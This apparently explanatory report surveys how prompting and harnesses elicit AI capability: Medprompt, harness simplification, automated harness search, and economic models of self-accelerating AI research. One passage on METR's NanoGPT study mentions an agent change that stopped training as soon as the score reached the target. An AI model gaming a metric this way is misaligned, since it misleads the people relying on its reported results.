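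Individual techniques became less helpful in newer models, but the gain from the best technique tested on each model did not clearly shrink. That technique added 8.3 functions for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7.7 for GPT-4o, and in the other two families it added more for the newer model than for the older one.

These differences are small, since each function counts for about half a percentage point, and picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates the gain. GPT-4o was barely better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on these tasks, so comparing them provides little evidence about what happens when a model becomes much more capable. Mistral Large is both newer and larger than Mistral 7B, with 123 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

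The study came out in 2026, but the newest models it tested are from 2024. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison of prompts on models released in 2026.

### Medprompt, part by part

Medprompt is a good technique to follow from one generation to the next, because Microsoft researchers tested its parts separately on a later model. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, designed it to get better medical answers from GPT-4 without retraining. It works like this:

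1. For each exam question, software finds similar questions in a training set and puts them in the prompt as solved examples.
2. The examples include working that GPT-4 wrote itself. The team discarded any whose working led to the wrong answer.
3. GPT-4 answers the question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Medprompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by about 9 points to 90.2%. That beat Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine. To avoid tuning the method to the test, the team set aside 20% of each benchmark until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those questions than on the rest.

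A year later, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA when prompted with only the question. Medprompt's techniques had mixed effects on the model. Putting five solved examples in the prompt significantly lowered its MedQA score, and examples hurt on average across the benchmarks. An instruction to reason step by step was unnecessary, and OpenAI advised against it. But voting over several answers with shuffled options raised the score on every benchmark.

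Training had taught o1-preview to write out its reasoning, so prompting it to do so was redundant. Its answers still varied from one run to the next, so a majority vote could correct occasional mistakes. It is less clear why the examples hurt performance. Nori and colleagues suggest that the examples may have confused the model.

GPT-4 with Medprompt still outscored o1-preview on a set of clinical knowledge questions, 95.8% to 93.6%. o1-preview also cost more to run, so GPT-4o with a prompting method like Medprompt remained a reasonable choice for users on a budget.

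### How developers build a technique into a model

Internalising a technique means training a model to do by default what previously needed a prompt or harness. Developers usually internalise chain-of-thought prompting through reinforcement learning. Attempts with careful working are right more often and earn more reward, so the model learns to write out its working without being asked.

A developer can also run a model in a harness and train a model on the records of successful runs, as Gai and colleagues did with their student models. Or it can train the model under the conditions in which its products will use it, as OpenAI does with long conversations that software has summarised.

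Once a model uses a technique without being prompted to, its score with a plain prompt rises. Prompting for the technique then appears to add nothing, even if the behaviour matters as much as before. The user also still pays for the extra tokens. Switching the behaviour off is a fairer test of whether it has lost its value, and this is possible with models whose reasoning is optional.

Voting is harder to internalise because it requires several answers. A model that writes a single answer could consider several approaches within one chain of thought, but an early mistake might influence all of them.

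### Parts that Anthropic removed from its harnesses

Engineers at AI companies run into the same problem when a new model makes part of a harness unnecessary. An Anthropic engineering post describes a harness for building complete applications over several hours. An earlier version used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish too early as it approached what it treated as its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, so the harness periodically reset the context by starting a new agent with a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so Anthropic's engineer removed the resets.

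The next version had three agents. A planner turned a short request into a detailed specification, a generator built the application one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the result looking for faults. With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work into single features, and the generator still worked coherently for more than two hours.

The planner stayed because without it the generator built applications with fewer features. The evaluator stayed too, but it checked the work at the end instead of after each feature. It was a waste of money on tasks Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it was still useful on harder ones. In a music program, for example, it found that the record button changed when clicked but recorded nothing.

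This is one engineer's judgement of a few applications, with no benchmark scores. When the engineer first removed many parts of the harness at once, it performed worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. The post concludes that the range of useful harnesses shifts as models improve, rather than shrinking.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports results that fit this view. On BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for hard-to-find facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.6 scored 84%. The newer models were better at deciding what to keep in the summary, so the same harness feature became more useful. However, Anthropic was testing its own products, and the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from better summaries and how much from better searching.

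A new model can also make a previously useless feature worthwhile. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, earlier models couldn't handle several computers at once, so the company's engineers originally gave each agent only one.

*Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* reports that harness improvements made for one model often weaken, disappear or do harm on a newer one, because they were fitted to the older model's behavior. That would explain why a particular harness becomes less useful on newer models, but it leaves open whether someone could build an equally helpful one for the new model.

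### Commercial harnesses against simple ones

If newer models need less help, elaborate harnesses should have little advantage over simple ones. In February 2026, METR tested this on its time-horizon tasks by running Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and a basic ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. Triframe is METR's own harness, which generates several possible actions at each step and picks the best.

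METR used a bootstrap to see how much chance could matter, resampling the results many times and counting how often one harness did better than the other. Two equally good harnesses would each do better in about half the samples. For the difference to be significant at the usual 95% level, one harness would have to do better in more than 97.5% of them.

| Model | Comparison | Share of samples won by the commercial harness |
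|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code against ReAct | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Codex against Triframe | 14.5% |

Neither difference is significant, and if anything Codex did worse. This doesn't prove that the harnesses are equally good, since the tests could have missed a moderate difference. The choice of baselines also slightly favours METR, because each model was compared in the METR harness where it had done better in preliminary tests, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for people who check in on the work. No user was present in these tests, but GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help.

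METR's result is weak evidence that harness gains have faded, because METR also found no major improvement when it tried Claude Code with earlier models, first Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and later Claude Opus 4. Claude Code apparently had no large advantage on these tasks to begin with.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences with models from 2026. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace predicted in advance that stronger models would depend less on the harness, then ran five models in three harnesses. One was a ReAct loop, one wrote a plan before acting, and one divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. These are the gaps between the best and worst harness for the three Claude models:

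| Model | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |

The prediction held on the easier tasks but failed on the harder ones, where the strongest Claude model had the largest gap. This makes sense if a harness matters most near the limit of a model's ability, as Anthropic's engineer found with the evaluator.

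The 28-point gap is less reliable than it looks. The table leaves out attempts that a software fault spoiled, and counting them as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. The ReAct loop also had different tools from the other two harnesses. Starace ran every model with its built-in reasoning turned off, so a harness that asks for a plan may just have restored some of what the models normally do by themselves. GPT-5.5 had gaps of only 4 and 6 points, so the result doesn't hold for every strong model.

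Other evidence on the total gain is mixed too. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between a simple and a richer harness narrowed as Claude improved. But newer models often gained more than older ones from large token budgets, and on ARC-AGI-3 a change of harness still raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points. Total gains may be shrinking on tasks that models can nearly do unaided but persisting on harder ones.

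### Old models in new harnesses

The most useful test for forecasting would run in the other direction. Take a model from a few years ago, put it in the best harness available today and see how much of the progress since then it recovers. That share would be

share = [S(old model, new harness) − S(old model, old harness)] / [S(new model, new harness) − S(old model, old harness)]

The closer the share is to 1, the more of the progress needed no new weights.

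No published study appears to have run a model from 2023 or 2024 in the leading harnesses of 2026 and compared it with current models on the same tasks. The Terminal-Bench results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 illustrate how such a study could divide the gain between model and harness. Going from GPT-5 in Terminus 2 to GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI added 27.7 points. The harness accounts for 14.4 of those points (52%) if we change it first, but only 8.9 (32%) if we upgrade the model first. However, these models came out within months of each other, and the two harnesses are competing alternatives rather than an old one and a new one.

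*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) resembles a comparison of harnesses from different years in one respect, since it has stronger models build harnesses for weaker ones. But it compares the models that build the harnesses.

The BrowseComp scores suggest that an old model may not be able to use every feature of a new harness. A larger compaction budget did not improve Sonnet 4.5's score, although a folder for saving notes raised its score on a related benchmark from 60.4% to 67.2%. A fair test would therefore have to let engineers adapt the new harness to the old model, because a low score might otherwise only show that the two were a bad match.

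## Automated search for better prompts and harnesses

To improve a harness by hand, an engineer reads the failed attempts, changes something and runs the tests again. Models can now do this too. An automated search can try a hundred versions when a person may only have time for a dozen, so it usually gives a better lower bound on the capability that can be elicited from the model.

### The search loop

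Suppose a model answers customers' questions about their orders, and its harness shows it the five most recent messages. It gets 60 of 100 test questions right. A second model, the proposer, receives the harness's code and the 40 failed conversations. Many of those customers gave their order number at the start of a long exchange, so the proposer rewrites the harness to keep that number in view. The new version gets 66 right, and the search program stores it next to the old one. The proposer then writes another version, starting from anything in the store. After a fixed number of rounds, the program returns

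chosen harness = the stored harness h with the largest average of r(h, xᵢ) over the search tasks xᵢ

where r is 1 if the model solves the task with that harness and 0 if it fails. These averages can be noisy. *WHALE* (2026), which combines harness search with training the weights, has the model try each task only once per harness.

GEPA runs a loop like this on prompts. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, an earlier project that *AI4AI at Test-Time* cites, runs one on whole agents, using a "meta-agent" that writes new agents as computer programs.

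In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) changed what the proposer sees by saving every earlier harness in a folder with its code, scores and a full record of its runs. The proposer, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, searches the folder with ordinary commands. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. In one search, two early candidates each combined a structural fix with a new prompt, and both did worse than before. The proposer identified the prompt as the likely cause, tried the structural changes without it, and later made a smaller addition that produced the best candidate of the run.

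The full records made a big difference. These are the best scores that each method reached on the search tasks in text classification:

| Method | Best score |
|---|---|
| Independent proposals, no search | 44.2% |
| GEPA | 40.2% |
| OpenEvolve | 43.3% |
| TTT-Discover | 45.6% |
| Meta-Harness, scores and code only | 41.3% |
| Meta-Harness, with summaries added | 38.7% |
| Meta-Harness, full records | 56.7% |

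Asking for many independent harnesses beat two of the three rival search methods, as well as both cut-down versions of Meta-Harness. So repeating the loop helped little here unless the proposer could find out why earlier versions had failed. The rival methods were built for smaller problems, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

Lee and colleagues think this kind of search became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved. The model inside the harness stays fixed, but the search still needs a good proposer, which has to be trained.

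### Scores on tasks outside the search

The next table compares the harnesses that Meta-Harness found with the best alternative that Lee and colleagues list. The last column shows how much the final test differed from the search.

| Test | Best alternative | Meta-Harness | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets | 40.9% | 48.6% | Questions |
| Text classification, nine datasets | 70.2% | 73.1% | Datasets |
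| Olympiad-level mathematics, average of five models | 38.1% | 38.8% | Problems, and four of the models |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 76.4% | Nothing |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5% | 37.6% | Nothing |

The first row shows the strongest result. It compares the new harness with ACE, a hand-designed harness that builds up written notes as it sees more examples, using gpt-oss-120b as the model. The new harness beat ACE by 16 points at predicting criminal charges and by 9 at predicting diseases from symptoms, but was 2 points worse at predicting chemical reactants. It should also be cheaper to use, because it added only 11,400 tokens of context, compared with 50,800 for ACE.

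The mathematics result is weaker than the paper's headline gain of 4.7 points suggests. That figure compares models that had no help with a new harness that could look up examples in a library of at least 500,000 solved problems. Two standard ways of searching the same library added 3.4 and 4.0 points, so most of the benefit came from having the library. The automated search improved on the better standard method by less than a point.

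On Terminal-Bench, the search and the final test used the same 89 command-line tasks. The harness for Opus 4.6 scored 1.7 points higher than Terminus-KIRA, one of the two harnesses the search started from, which is a difference of one or two tasks. (Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the 81.8% from the public code of the harness that holds that record.)

A typical search tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. The mathematics search was larger, with 109 harnesses and 250 problems. Running each harness once on every problem would take about 27,000 attempts, slightly more than the 24,000 that Agrawal and colleagues used for each reinforcement learning run they compared with GEPA. A search like this therefore doesn't necessarily use less compute than a small training run, although the compute per attempt varies a lot.

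### Stronger models building for weaker ones

*AI4AI at Test-Time* tested how well different models build harnesses for a weaker "target" model. The questions came from four benchmarks about what people believe and want. For example, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, Ben moves them, and the target must predict where Anna will look. Each builder had 195 labelled questions for trying out ideas, and its finished harness was then tested on 3,900 questions.

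GPT-5.4-mini was the target in 57 of the 72 runs. Its average score in those runs rose from 0.488 with a plain prompt to 0.763. The best harness, built by GPT-5.5, reached 0.912. GPT-5.4, the larger model in the same family, scored 0.619 with the plain prompt. A harness that people had designed for such questions scored 0.939, higher than any of the automated ones.

Not all of that gain came from GPT-5.4-mini, because many builders wrote ordinary programs that answered questions without calling the target model. On BigToM, whose questions follow templates, code answered about 94% of the questions on average in the runs that recorded this. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a harness that scored 0.879 with code and fixed rules answering essentially every question. That harness would have scored nearly the same with any other target, so its score measures how much Opus 4.7 could write down in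 advance and is almost no evidence of what GPT-5.4-mini's weights contain.

The runs in which GPT-5.4-mini built a harness for itself are better evidence about elicitation. Its score rose by 0.193, to 0.681 on average. Code still produced the answers to between 31% and 75% of the questions, but GPT-5.4-mini had written that code itself. A model with fixed weights can therefore improve its own harness considerably, at least on questions as regular as these.

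Five builders also made harnesses for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 0.761 with a plain prompt. Using the same five builders for both targets gives this comparison:

| Target | Plain prompt | With harness | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.488 | 0.750 | 0.262 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.761 | 0.871 | 0.110 | 46% |

*AI4AI at Test-Time* calls this a "headroom law" because gains were larger where the plain score left more room for improvement. Part of that correlation is automatic, since a low plain score increases both the headroom and the measured gain. The last column shows that the harnesses removed roughly the same share of errors from both models.

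Even so, Gemini, the stronger model, benefited on a narrower range of tasks. Nearly all of its gain came from BigToM, where its initial score of 0.49 was about the same as guessing. The harness made Gemini worse in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, but never made GPT-5.4-mini worse. Extra rules can cause a model to fail on questions it was already getting right, so a builder would do better not to add rules for the parts of a task the model already handles well.

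### Overfitting to the search tasks

A search keeps whatever scores highest, and a harness can score highest by luck. Suppose 40 harnesses are equally good, each with a true success rate of 50%. On a set of 50 tasks, chance alone moves a score by about 7 points in either direction. The best of the 40 will typically score about 65%, and on new tasks it will fall back to 50%. With 1,000 search tasks, the winner would score only about 53%. (This treats the 40 scores as independent. In practice they share the same tasks, so the effect is smaller.)

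Overfitting to the search tasks gets worse when more harnesses are tried, and when the proposer reads the failures and writes rules to fit them. In Meta-Harness's text classification, the best score on the search tasks was 56.7%, while the selected harness scored 48.6% on the test. Harder test questions could explain some of the 8-point gap, but overfitting would also produce a gap in this direction.

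The gap was much smaller in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, where the best score on the 195 practice questions exceeded the test score by only 0.021 on average. One likely reason is that builders checked their work only about five times per run, so they had few chances to pick a version that scored well by luck. The test questions also came from the same four benchmarks as the practice questions. A rule that works on 60 questions from a template will probably work on the next 1,000, even if it is useless on other kinds of questions.

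*HERO* (2026), which reran Meta-Harness as a baseline on four programming benchmarks, keeps the original harness if no candidate beats it. This is a sensible precaution, but the comparison uses the same pool of tasks as the search, so a candidate can still win by chance.

Lee and colleagues argue that overfitting is easier to spot in a harness than in weights, because anyone reading the code would notice a list of memorised answers. They searched their Terminal-Bench harnesses for text copied from particular tasks. But a harness can be overfitted without containing any answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a rule for choosing prompts looked general but failed on a new banking task.

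Meta-Harness's lead over ACE shrank from 7.7 points to 2.9 on nine datasets that the search had never used. These datasets were easier, so there were fewer errors left to remove, but the relative reduction in errors was similar: Meta-Harness made about 13% fewer errors than ACE on the original datasets and 10% fewer on the new ones. Its results on individual new datasets ranged from 12.6 points better than ACE to 7 points worse. So a good part of what the search found carried over to new datasets, but a user with a new task would still have to test the harness before relying on it.

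### Transfer to another model

Developers replace their models every few months, so a harness that works on only one model soon stops being useful. In the mathematics experiment, Lee and colleagues chose the harness using gpt-oss-20b and then ran it unchanged on five models. They call all five "held-out", although one of them is gpt-oss-20b itself. That model scored 3.0 points higher than it did without the library, and the other four, from OpenAI and Google, gained about 5 points on average.

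This is encouraging, but most of the gain came from the library of solved problems, which would help many models whatever the harness. The result also doesn't show how much was lost in the transfer, because nobody searched for a harness for each of the other four models. GEPA made that comparison, and prompts evolved on another model gave about three-quarters of the gain from prompts evolved on the target model itself.

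Whether a harness transfers probably depends on what it does. A harness that fetches useful examples or explains the task gives any model information it lacked. One that works around a flaw in a particular model's behavior is useless once the next model doesn't have that flaw, as with the context resets that Anthropic's engineer removed. A proper test would search for a harness separately on an old model and a new one, then run both harnesses on both models, ideally on tasks neither search had used.

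### Do the gains continue with more spending?

Studies of harness search provide only hints about whether it keeps finding improvements as more money is spent on it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, the number of times a builder checked its harness was only weakly correlated with the final score (0.17). More reasoning did help, with Opus 4.7's harnesses scoring 0.711 at its lowest reasoning effort and 0.856 at its highest.

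Better evidence on spending comes from studies of a related task, in which agents try to speed up the training of other models. The agents propose, score and keep changes in much the same way, but they are improving training experiments rather than harnesses, so these studies measure the return on agent spending in general.

METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. People had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR gave six models the record from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days on model calls and chips. It then calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget B at which an agent and a human get equal results:

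agent's speed-up in percent = B / $2,500

The $2,500 is METR's rough estimate of what a 1% speed-up costs in human labour, based on interviews with two contributors.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. Their logs showed progress, but when METR reran their final programs, the gains turned out to be noise, another case of the lucky-winner problem. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%.

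Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 corresponds to a speed-up of 1.3% under the formula. The rest of its budget therefore added only about 0.2 percentage points, while a person at METR's rate would have gained more than 2 points for another $6,000. In that sense, Opus 4.8's gains had nearly levelled off after a few thousand dollars.

METR describes the newer models' gains as still growing roughly log-linearly with spending, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 adds about as much as going from $500 to $1,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, by contrast, plateaued.

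The exact numbers are uncertain for several reasons. Each model had only one run. Opus 4.8's horizon also depends on what a 1% speed-up is assumed to cost people, falling to $120 if the cost is $1,000 and rising to $14,400 if it is $10,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and rejected the rest as brittle, including one that stopped training as soon as the score reached the target. METR's harness was also inefficient, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, although METR doubts that a more efficient one would have raised the maximum speed-up. The Decoder points out that the study left out newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

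Harness search might have better returns than this. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, and they give elicitation as an example. But NanoGPT is also easy to check, since a run takes less than two minutes, and the returns there still fell quickly.

*RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten agents up to 1,000 hours of chip time each to train a model, and found almost no correlation (−0.01) between the time they used and their benchmark gains. This compares different agents, so it doesn't show how any one of them would do with more chip time.

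*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) varied the spending of a single model. In this benchmark, one agent designs machine-learning experiments and a second, fixed agent carries them out. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time. The designing agent sees its scores on a validation set, but the test scores stay hidden until the end. A "compute multiplier" compares how much chip time two agents need to reach the same score.

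One comparison put Claude Opus 5 in a harness that made it keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began to predict results, set conditions for abandoning an experiment, and read more widely. It became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, so it would need about 29 hours to get as far as it previously did in 40. Total costs rose by 53%.

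The comparison covers only six tasks, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.86 to 2.18, and the harness may have made no difference or even done slight harm. If the estimate is right, the gain from the harness equals about 1.4 months of progress at the rate Jaffe and Sherburn measured for new models. Claude Opus 5.5 in the ordinary harness performed about as well as Opus 5 with the extra thinking, and the Opus 5 runs cost 42% more.

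## Models of progress when training runs stop growing

Several forecasters have modeled how far AI would progress if training runs stopped growing. In this scenario, AI companies keep training new models but never use more compute for a training run than they do today, while researchers, human or automated, keep improving everything else.

Most of these models assume developers can still train new AI systems at the old scale, so better training methods still help. They are less informative about a complete stop to training, but some of their equations can be applied to that case.

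### Unhobbling

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the opening essay of his series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner attributes AI progress to more training compute, more efficient algorithms, and "unhobbling". Unhobbling removes obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. For example, a model that has to answer a hard mathematics problem immediately can't use its full ability, and a chain of thought lets it work through the problem first.

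His examples include harnesses, tools and longer context windows, but also reinforcement learning from human ratings, which changes the weights. He also cites METR's tests of GPT-4, in which most of the gain came from OpenAI's training.

Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling the hardest driver to quantify, and he gives no overall figure for it. He does make a rough estimate for one part, the "test-time compute overhang". In 2024, he thought, models could reason coherently for only hundreds of tokens. Millions of tokens would be an increase of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In the board game Hex, a study he cites found that 1.2 orders of magnitude of extra inference compute could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If language models followed the same rule, the overhang would be worth

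4 / 1.2 ≈ 3.3

orders of magnitude of training compute. He rounds this to 3, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Models now work with millions of tokens, so they have already used much of this overhang. Reaching that scale required reinforcement learning as well as new harnesses, as Aschenbrenner thought it might.

In his account, elicitation can improve a system only by the size of the overhang. McFadyen and colleagues' tests with large token budgets showed that how much overhang remains depends on the task, and nobody has a general figure.

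### The SaferAI forecast

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024) tried to estimate how fast such gains accumulate. They did this for SaferAI, which works on risk assessments of advanced models. They wanted to forecast what an old model could do with new techniques, because a stolen or openly released model may become more dangerous over the years as people find better ways to use it.

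They collected compute-equivalent gains (the factor of extra training compute that each technique replaces), many of them from Davidson and colleagues, and adjusted them by judgement for an "average task". Then they sorted the techniques into five groups:

| Group | Estimated gain by late 2023 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on better data | 169 |
| Choosing among several solutions | 161 |
| Prompting | 45 |
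| Harnesses | 44 |
| Tools | 16 |

Techniques overlap, so multiplying these numbers would exaggerate the total. Lifland and colleagues gave each further group less weight:

total gain = G₁ × G₂^M × G₃^(M²) × G₄^(M³) × G₅^(M⁴)

G₁ is the largest gain, G₂ the next largest, and so on. M is a "composability constant". At M = 1 the gains would multiply in full, and at M = 0 only the largest would count. With the chosen value of M = 0.6, the gains in the table combine to about 45,000. Prompting and harnesses alone, which leave the weights unchanged, give 45 × 44^0.6, or about 440.

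The total rose roughly tenfold a year, but this rate depends heavily on M, falling to 4-fold if M is 0.3 and rising to 40-fold if M is 0.8. There was hardly any evidence for choosing between these values. In one test on HotpotQA, two harness techniques with separate gains of about 400 and 4 gave about 1,850 together, so they combined fully, but that is a single result.

Lifland and colleagues say their write-up contains a lot of guesswork and ask readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. They also point out that newer techniques tend to use more inference compute, so part of the trend comes from the extra compute. Researchers keep designing techniques for the latest models, so a timeline of published gains can't show how soon an old model would stop improving.

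They expect the trend to stop at some point. They argue that no prompt or harness would in practice make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, so GPT-2's total gain there must be less than 10,000-fold. At tenfold a year, the trend would reach that limit in four years.

The formula doesn't include a limit on how much elicitation can improve a model, and the GPT-2 figure is an illustration rather than a measurement. Lifland and colleagues recommended experiments that add techniques while holding the model fixed, but a long-run version of that test has yet to be done.

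### A loop between training and inference

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would speed itself up with no growth in compute or human labour. In an appendix, they separate two kinds of software progress. Training efficiency determines how capable a model developers get from a training run of a given size. Inference efficiency determines how much work they get from the chips that run the model:

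effective inference compute = inference efficiency × inference compute

If a new harness lets research agents do the same work with half the tokens, the same chips can run twice as many agents. This can feed back into training:

1. A more capable model finds better inference methods.
2. The same chips then do more AI research.
3. That research finds better training methods.
4. Developers use them to train a more capable model at the old scale.

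There is also a shorter "core" loop, in which a more capable model improves training methods directly. The strength of each loop depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If inference compute and human labour stay fixed, progress accelerates when

a × c / (1 − s) + q × m × c / [(1 − s) × (1 − u)] > 1

The first term is the core loop and the second is the loop through inference. The letters stand for these elasticities:

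- c is the response of capability to training efficiency.
- a is the response of the pace of training research to capability.
- q is the response of the pace of inference research to capability.
- m is the response of the pace of training research to effective inference compute.
- s and u measure how far each kind of efficiency speeds up its own further improvement. The condition assumes that both are below 1.

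In a made-up example where the core loop is 0.8, c is 1, s is 0, q is 0.5, and m and u are both 0.2, the inference loop adds 0.125. The total is 0.925, and growth gradually slows. Raising m to 0.4 brings the total to 1.05, and growth accelerates. The inference loop can therefore determine whether growth slows or accelerates, even when it is much weaker than the core loop.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the inference loop is currently weak. They base this on METR's NanoGPT test, in which agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. They take this as a sign that m falls quickly as agents get more inference compute. If m reaches zero, the loop disappears. But the test covers only one task and gives no estimate of q or u.

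They also think the core loop is too weak at present. By their calibration, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark scores, raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. Claude models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Over roughly that period, the reported productivity benefit for Anthropic's engineers went from about nothing to 4-fold, which works out at

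4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the 4-fold figure very likely too high. They also think the return per point has been rising, so they don't rule out acceleration in the near future.

If training stopped altogether, a model's capability would stay constant in these equations and both loops through training would stop. Gains in inference efficiency could still lead to further gains, because better inference methods would let the same chips do more research on inference. That process would accelerate only if u were greater than 1. Nobody has measured u, which best represents the limit of elicitation because it would fall as the easy improvements to harnesses ran out.

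The paper also describes how AI-driven progress could come in a short burst. If AI mainly speeds up easily checked work such as elicitation, other work could become the bottleneck. For example, if two necessary steps use equal compute and AI improves only one, total efficiency would only double even if that step needed no compute at all.

### Doing tasks more cheaply and doing new ones

Running more copies of a model isn't the same as having a better one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. No number of first-year computer science students would plausibly do better AI research than he does.

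Tadepalli defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as the output per unit of compute on those tasks. Each puts its own ceiling on research:

research capacity ≤ L + X

research capacity ≤ L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, and X is the AI workforce, measured in equivalent researchers. α is the share of tasks that AI can do. σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61.

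Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough compute to do the work of 300 more. Its research capacity can't exceed that of 400 researchers, even if AI learns to do nearly every task, because the same compute then has to cover more tasks. If AI can do half the tasks and compute becomes free, capacity still can't exceed that of about 590 researchers, because people have to do the other half.

By these definitions, a harness improves efficiency if it lets AI do the same research with fewer tokens, or get better results for the same compute on a task it already does. A harness improves capability if it makes a new kind of research task possible. If it needs a hundred attempts and a verifier to do so, it still adds to the tasks AI can do, but it uses up a lot of the AI workforce.

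For research to accelerate with compute and staff fixed, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both the effective AI workforce and the ceiling set by human-only tasks. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of effort produces 1.07 doublings of the workforce and 3.45 of the ceiling, so the workforce barely grows fast enough. Both numbers exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he says this share is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The workforce number was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

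These estimates don't isolate elicitation. Tadepalli's main evidence on efficiency is Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the inference compute needed for a given GPQA Diamond score fell about 3.2-fold a year, but that fall came from new models. For capability, he uses the 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon that an earlier study attributed to better algorithms. Much of that 46% presumably came from training too.

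His formula can still show what elicitation would have to achieve if the weights were fixed. The figure of 3.45 comes from

k × p × g / [(1 − σ) × r] = 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86)

k describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks, p is the 46% share, and g and r are the yearly growth rates of the time horizon and of research staff, on a logarithmic scale. The result stays above 1 as long as p is more than about 0.13. At the historical growth in staff, better prompts and harnesses would therefore have to double a fixed model's time horizon about every 2.7 years. To meet the efficiency condition, they would also have to cut the compute needed for a given task by a factor of 2.4 each year.

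There is little evidence of the required growth in time horizons. METR found that Claude Code and Codex did not significantly outperform simpler harnesses on its tasks, and nobody appears to have tracked one fixed model's time horizon over several years. Tadepalli's model has no separate limit for elicitation, so the growth rates of efficiency and time horizon on unchanged weights would take the place of one.

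### Would researchers run out of compute?

Tadepalli leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their two-sector model for simplicity. This compute could be the main constraint. According to one estimate they cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and 90% went into experiments. If a company had a million automated researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers might be waiting to run experiments.

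*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models progress as directly dependent on compute. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast, and if compute stops growing, the horizon does too. In the paper's data on two families of open models, the relationship between training compute and time horizon is roughly a straight line within each family when both are on logarithmic scales. This supports one part of the paper's model, but it doesn't show how much researchers could achieve with a fixed amount of compute.

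The research organisation Forethought has published much of the opposing case. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) accept that compute-heavy experiments are a potential bottleneck but find possible workarounds. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, and further improvements could let the same chips run more of them.

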